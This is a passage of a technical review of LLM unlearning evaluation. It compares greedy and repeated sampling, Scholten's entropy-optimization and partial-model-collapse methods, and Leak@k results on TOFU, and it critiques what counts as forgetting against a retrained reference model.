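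Even a corrected guarantee covers only the prompts in the test. Cheng, Huang and Wang (2025), in *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning*, respond that Scholten's evaluation randomizes the answers but leaves the question fixed. They used NPO to make a Llama-2-7B model forget 5% of TOFU. When they used the wording from the training data to ask for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City, the model gave a wrong name. When they instead asked for the "complete name of the imaginary author" and wrote out the date of birth, it gave the correct name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

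Their method uses a second language model to reword each question in many ways. They sample several answers to each version from the unlearned model and calculate the average probability it assigns to them. A reworded question stays in the test only if this average is at least as high as for the original question. They chose this filter because higher probabilities tended to go with more leakage, with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8 for most of the questions they checked.

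On the Harry Potter questions, Cheng and colleagues found cases with a leak probability above 0.6 that sampling with the original wording had not identified as high-risk. This supports their objection, but the filter deliberately favours wordings likely to cause leaks, so the result is a stress test and doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would see a leak.

Scholten's bounds assume independent draws from one distribution, but several answers to the same rewording of a question are related, because a rewording that tends to draw out leaks affects all of them. Pooling the answers can therefore give a bound for the wordings tested, but not for every way of asking the question. A tester could get a guarantee about average leakage by drawing a new wording for each answer, though the average could be low even if one wording leaks every time.

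Cheng and colleagues also got a different ranking of unlearning methods. In Scholten's TOFU results, RMU had by far the highest sampled mean, at 0.60. In Cheng and colleagues' results, which used the same Phi-1.5 model, RMU had the lowest mean of the six existing methods, at 0.24, but the largest standard deviation. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Cheng and colleagues removed 10 authors instead of 20, trained for 5 passes through the data instead of 10, and varied the questions. But they suggest that a method's ranking depends heavily on how researchers set up the unlearning and the test.

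### Repeated sampling in 2026

The models in Scholten's experiments are now old, so their measured leak rates and toxicity are weak evidence about current models. The argument for sampling doesn't depend on those models, but unlearning researchers have adopted sampling unevenly. In November 2025, Reisizadeh and colleagues wrote that the main unlearning benchmarks still relied almost exclusively on greedy decoding.

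A year later, papers were using both sampled and greedy answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (September 2026) tests unlearned models with 200 sampled answers per question, at a temperature of 1 and with no top-p cutoff, and estimates the leakage someone would find in 64 attempts. It uses greedy decoding for a different test, which adds an optimized string to the prompt to try to recover the forgotten answer. *RA²* (October 2026) uses greedy answers of up to 32 tokens and ROUGE-L to check how well unlearned models still answer questions. This test covers abilities the model should keep, so missing a rare answer is less serious than missing a leak would be. However, it still cannot show how reliably a user would get a good answer.

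Google researchers have also used repeated sampling outside unlearning, to test the reliability of current models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Like Cheng and colleagues' work on unlearning, the benchmark samples several answers and varies the question. It measures mistakes rather than leaks, but it shows that even the strongest models of late 2026 can get a question right once and fail on another try or a slightly different wording.

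## Two unlearning methods and how they fared under repeated sampling

Scholten has also developed two unlearning methods meant to stop leaks in sampled answers. Entropy optimization, from the ICLR 2025 paper, makes a model's answers to questions about what it should forget less varied. Partial model collapse, from July 2025, trains a model on the answers it generates that differ most from its original answer.

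### Entropy optimization

Entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. With the earlier probabilities of 0.60 for Frank, 0.25 for Peter, 0.10 for Ron and 0.05 for Sarah, the entropy is 1.03. If Frank had 0.97 and the other names 0.01 each, the entropy would be 0.17, and Ron would appear in one answer in a hundred instead of one in ten.

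Scholten and colleagues add entropy to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

*L* = *L*_unlearn + λ_f *H*_forget + λ_r *H*_retain.

Here *L*_unlearn is the loss of an existing method (NPO in the experiments), and the two *H* terms are the average entropy per token on the forget set and the retain set. The weight λ_f is positive, so training makes answers to forget questions more predictable, while λ_r is slightly negative, which keeps other answers varied.

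Lowering the entropy concentrates probability on whichever answer is already most likely. If that answer were the secret, "Ron", the entropy term would make the model leak it more often. The method therefore depends on NPO to make another answer more likely than the secret.

While the model generates text, a temperature rule then averages the probability of the most likely token over the answer so far. If the average exceeds 0.9, the rule sets the temperature to 0 (greedy decoding). Scholten and colleagues chose 0.9 because their models' average confidence stayed well below it during training, and they found that the rule hardly affected the variety of other answers. The rule isn't part of the model's weights, so anyone who runs the weights with their own software can leave it out.

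On TOFU, with 20 authors to forget, the loss and the rule together cut NPO's ED score from 0.34 to 0.20. Most of the drop came from the standard deviation, which fell from 0.06 to zero. The mean fell only from 0.21 to 0.20, so the average answer shared about as much wording with the reference as before. This is an improvement if the remaining overlap is harmless, but if the most likely answer to a question still contains information the model was meant to forget, the model would now leak it almost every time.

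The model's other abilities declined only slightly. With λ_f at 1 and no retain term, its utility score on TOFU fell from 0.503 to 0.492 when it had to forget 20 authors, and to 0.469 when it had to forget 10. Lowering the temperature would also reduce variation, but it would do so for every question.

### Training a model on its own answers

Entropy optimization with NPO has to train on the answers the model is supposed to forget. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*. They instead use model collapse, the loss of information that occurs when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. If a model gives a certain answer 10% of the time and then trains only on ten of its own answers, there is a 35% chance that the answer is not among them. Once the answer's probability reaches zero, it cannot come back.

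Partial model collapse aims to cause this loss only for the forget questions:

1. Sample several answers to a forget question from the current model.
2. Give each answer a reward of 1 minus its ROUGE-L overlap with the model's original greedy answer.
3. Train the model on the answer with the highest reward, along with ordinary examples from the retain set.
4. Repeat with fresh answers from the updated model.

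The theoretical version picks an answer at random in step 3, with higher rewards more likely to win. If *n* is the number of sampled answers and *r*(*x*) the reward of answer *x*, one round of training changes the probability of *x* to

*p*_new(*x*) = *p*_old(*x*) × E[*n* e^*r*(*x*) / (e^*r*(*x*) + Σ e^*r*(*x_i*))],

where the sum runs over the *n* − 1 competing answers. The factor is above 1 for an answer that usually beats its competitors, so high-reward answers gain probability in every round. Scholten and colleagues prove that the average of e^*r* converges to its maximum and its variance to zero. In the limit, the model gives only answers with the highest possible reward.

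For example, suppose a model gives its original answer (reward 0) 90% of the time and a completely different one (reward 1) 10% of the time. If the best of ten samples is always chosen, the original answer is chosen only when all ten samples repeat it, which has a 35% chance of happening. A model that perfectly learned the distribution of chosen answers would give the original answer 35% of the time after one round and about 0.003% after two.

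The theorem assumes that the model already has some chance of giving a maximum-reward answer, and that no question belongs to both the forget set and the retain set. It also assumes no sampling error and a model that can fit any distribution exactly. Real networks don't meet this last condition, because training on one question changes the weights they use for all the others. Because the theorem assumes no sampling error, its convergence comes entirely from selecting answers by reward, whereas ordinary model collapse comes largely from rare answers dropping out by chance.

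A maximum reward also doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. Any answer that shares no words with the original earns it, including an empty answer or a correct one in entirely different words.

Scholten and colleagues present the method's independence from the forgotten answers as a privacy advantage, and it helps when the original data is no longer available. But before unlearning in their TOFU experiments, the models' answers to the forget questions overlapped with the reference answers by 0.92 to 0.99 on average. The reward therefore still relies on nearly the same sensitive text, although the method never trains the model directly against it. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that the first sampled answers may contain sensitive information too.

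### Results on three models

Scholten and colleagues tested partial model collapse on Phi-1.5, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12b-it, again with 20 TOFU authors to forget. They compared it with six existing methods (four for Gemma) and tried 100 settings of each. On all three models, partial model collapse gave the best combinations of forgetting and retained performance.

This comparison used the ROUGE-L overlap between greedy answers and the reference answers. The method's reward penalizes almost the same quantity, so the measure favours the method.

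A separate test on Llama sampled 100 answers per question and kept the one that overlapped most with the reference answer. After partial model collapse, even this worst answer had no overlap for nearly every forget question. Most other methods leaked considerably. A model trained to reply "I don't know" leaked little until the testers dictated how its answers began. Partial model collapse withstood that test as well.

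However, Llama typically collapsed to giving empty answers. These can't leak anything, so the test is good evidence that the model no longer outputs the information, but weak evidence that the model no longer contains it. Empty answers about particular authors might also reveal which ones somebody wanted removed.

Scholten and colleagues also found two side effects of NPO that partial model collapse avoided. NPO lowered the probability of words from the forget set by 0.12 on average in unrelated Wikipedia text. For example, a model trained to forget that John Doe is a carpenter might become less likely to write "carpenter" in text that has nothing to do with him. In 84 multiple-choice questions about forgotten facts, NPO often made the correct option the least likely one, so an attacker could recover the fact by choosing the option with the lowest probability.

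The models mostly kept their general ability. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 76% to 69% for Phi and from 74% to 72% for Llama, and rose slightly for Gemma. The starting figures come from models not yet trained on TOFU, so part of the losses may be due to that training rather than to unlearning.

The new answers were less satisfactory, as they tended to be invented facts, gibberish or generic statements that no information is available. Scholten and colleagues leave rewards that penalize the first two to future work. They also did not test relearning, in which someone trains the unlearned model a little further to bring the information back, and they offer no formal guarantee that the model has unlearned anything.

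### The worst of many answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues ran an outside test of both methods in *Leak@k*, which they released in November 2025 and later revised. To capture the risk from repeated attempts, they measure the expected score of the worst of *k* answers:

leak@*k* = E[max(*S*₁, …, *S_k*)].

On TOFU, a language model scores each answer 1 if it implies the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. Leak@*k* is then the chance that at least one of *k* answers scores 1, averaged over the questions.

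In their tests, NPO's average leak rate was about the same under sampling as with greedy answers, even though many questions that had looked safe now leaked. Its greedy answers leaked on 19% of the questions. Under sampling, the leak rate on these questions fell from 100% to 62%, while on the other 81% it rose from zero to 11%, so the two changes nearly cancelled.

Scholten's binary bound also yields a limit for repeated attempts. If a tester sees no leaks in *n* answers, the upper bound on the chance of at least one leak in *k* further attempts is

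1 − α^(*k*/*n*).

With 1,024 clean answers and 99% confidence, this bound is 1 − 0.01^(128/1,024), or 44%, for 128 attempts. The 0.45% bound for a single answer is therefore much less reassuring if someone can keep asking. Getting the 128-attempt bound below 5% would take about 11,500 clean answers.

Leak@*k* is an estimate and has no such guarantee. Reisizadeh and colleagues sample 200 answers per question and calculate what share of all possible groups of *k* answers contains a leak. If none of the 200 leaks, the estimate for 128 attempts is zero, but the 99% upper bound on the chance of a leak is still 95%. If one leaks, the estimate jumps to 0.64 (128/200), so a single mistake by the automatic checker can greatly change the estimate for that question. Averaging over 400 questions reduces the effect of unlucky samples, but it doesn't correct for a checker that repeatedly makes the same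 kind of mistake.

They tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 20 authors to forget, sampling at temperature 1 with no top-p cutoff. The last column gives the average score of sampled answers to questions about what the model should retain, where higher is better.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
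| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| NPO with the entropy term | 0.246 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| Partial model collapse | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

The entropy term didn't help here, but Reisizadeh and colleagues didn't test Scholten's full method. The version they describe has only a loss, without the temperature rule or the term that keeps other answers varied, and they trained it with a tenth of Scholten's learning rate. Its greedy answers leaked on 25% of the questions, compared with 19% for plain NPO, which suggests that it had unlearned less to begin with.

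Partial model collapse did far better than NPO, which is the strongest independent support for either of Scholten's methods. But it also reduced the model's retained performance by over a third, a much worse result than in Scholten's own experiments. The smaller model, the stricter test and the training settings may explain some of the difference. Scholten and colleagues found that the course of the collapse depends heavily on the training settings.

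RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, also repeatedly samples the model's answers, but trains the model against those that leak. This requires the correct answers, which partial model collapse doesn't need. In training, RULE can find leaks with the same kind of automatic check that the test uses to count them, which may inflate its score.

### What the retrained model shows

The retrained model had never seen the 20 authors, yet it gave a correct answer 17% of the time. With 128 attempts at each question, it answered 62% of the questions correctly at least once. A correct sampled answer can therefore be a lucky guess rather than something the model remembers, and errors by the automatic checker may add to the count.

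The remaining TOFU authors may also make guessing easier. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU authors. Its accuracy improved significantly on unseen questions about different TOFU authors. They conclude that the benchmark contains patterns that carry over from one author to another. Some of the gain could also come from practice with the question format.

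If unlearning means behaving like a model that never saw the data, the target for leak@1 is the retrained model's 0.169, not zero. NPO is fairly close at 0.206. Partial model collapse, at 0.010, and RULE are both further from the retrained model than the original model was before unlearning.

Scholten and colleagues anticipated the comparison with a retrained model. They say they aim to remove information from a model's outputs, and that a model may output information it never trained on, for instance by inferring it from other data. They concede that this is closer to alignment than to unlearning in the usual sense, but consider it a critical part of the problem. They also argue that a single retrained model is a poor reference, because training involves chance and can produce models with substantially different properties.

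The point about chance is fair, but it is a reason to train several reference models, which is feasible on TOFU and would show whether chance could account for a gap as wide as 0.010 to 0.169. Scholten and colleagues also argue that a model that still leaks under sampling cannot have converged to one that never saw the data. That is hard to reconcile with the retrained model's score of 0.622, unless a leak means something more than a correct answer.

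Their narrower aim fits a 2025 position paper by Leo Schwinn, Scholten and others, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. Scholten and colleagues cite it to support splitting complex goals into simpler ones that researchers can measure. It is easier to measure whether a model's sampled answers contain a name than whether its training data has lost all influence.

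In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) think the narrower aim needs a different name. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for making a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified set of data. They class partial model collapse as knowledge editing, which overwrites answers instead of removing the data's influence. The label fits only loosely, because editing normally starts from a chosen replacement answer, which partial model collapse doesn't have.

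In one of their examples, a company trains a model on someone else's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to undo this. The model could refuse every problem from that dataset and still be better at mathematics from having trained on them. It would pass an unlearning test based on its answers to those problems, but comparing it with a retrained model on new problems could reveal the remaining benefit.

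Yoon and colleagues accept that keeping information out of the answers is often enough when disclosure is the only concern. An answer rate below the retrained model's is no drawback when the information is a leaked password, but it isn't evidence that a request to delete training data has been met.

Relearning tests are meant to detect information that a model still stores but doesn't output. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which unlearning with RMU cut a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and further training on just five examples from the retain set brought it back to 62.4%. But their own TOFU result suggests that extra training can also teach a model to answer questions about authors it has never seen. To test partial model collapse this way, one would therefore have to give a retrained model the same extra training, and count as hidden knowledge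 only what the unlearned model recovers beyond what the retrained model learns.
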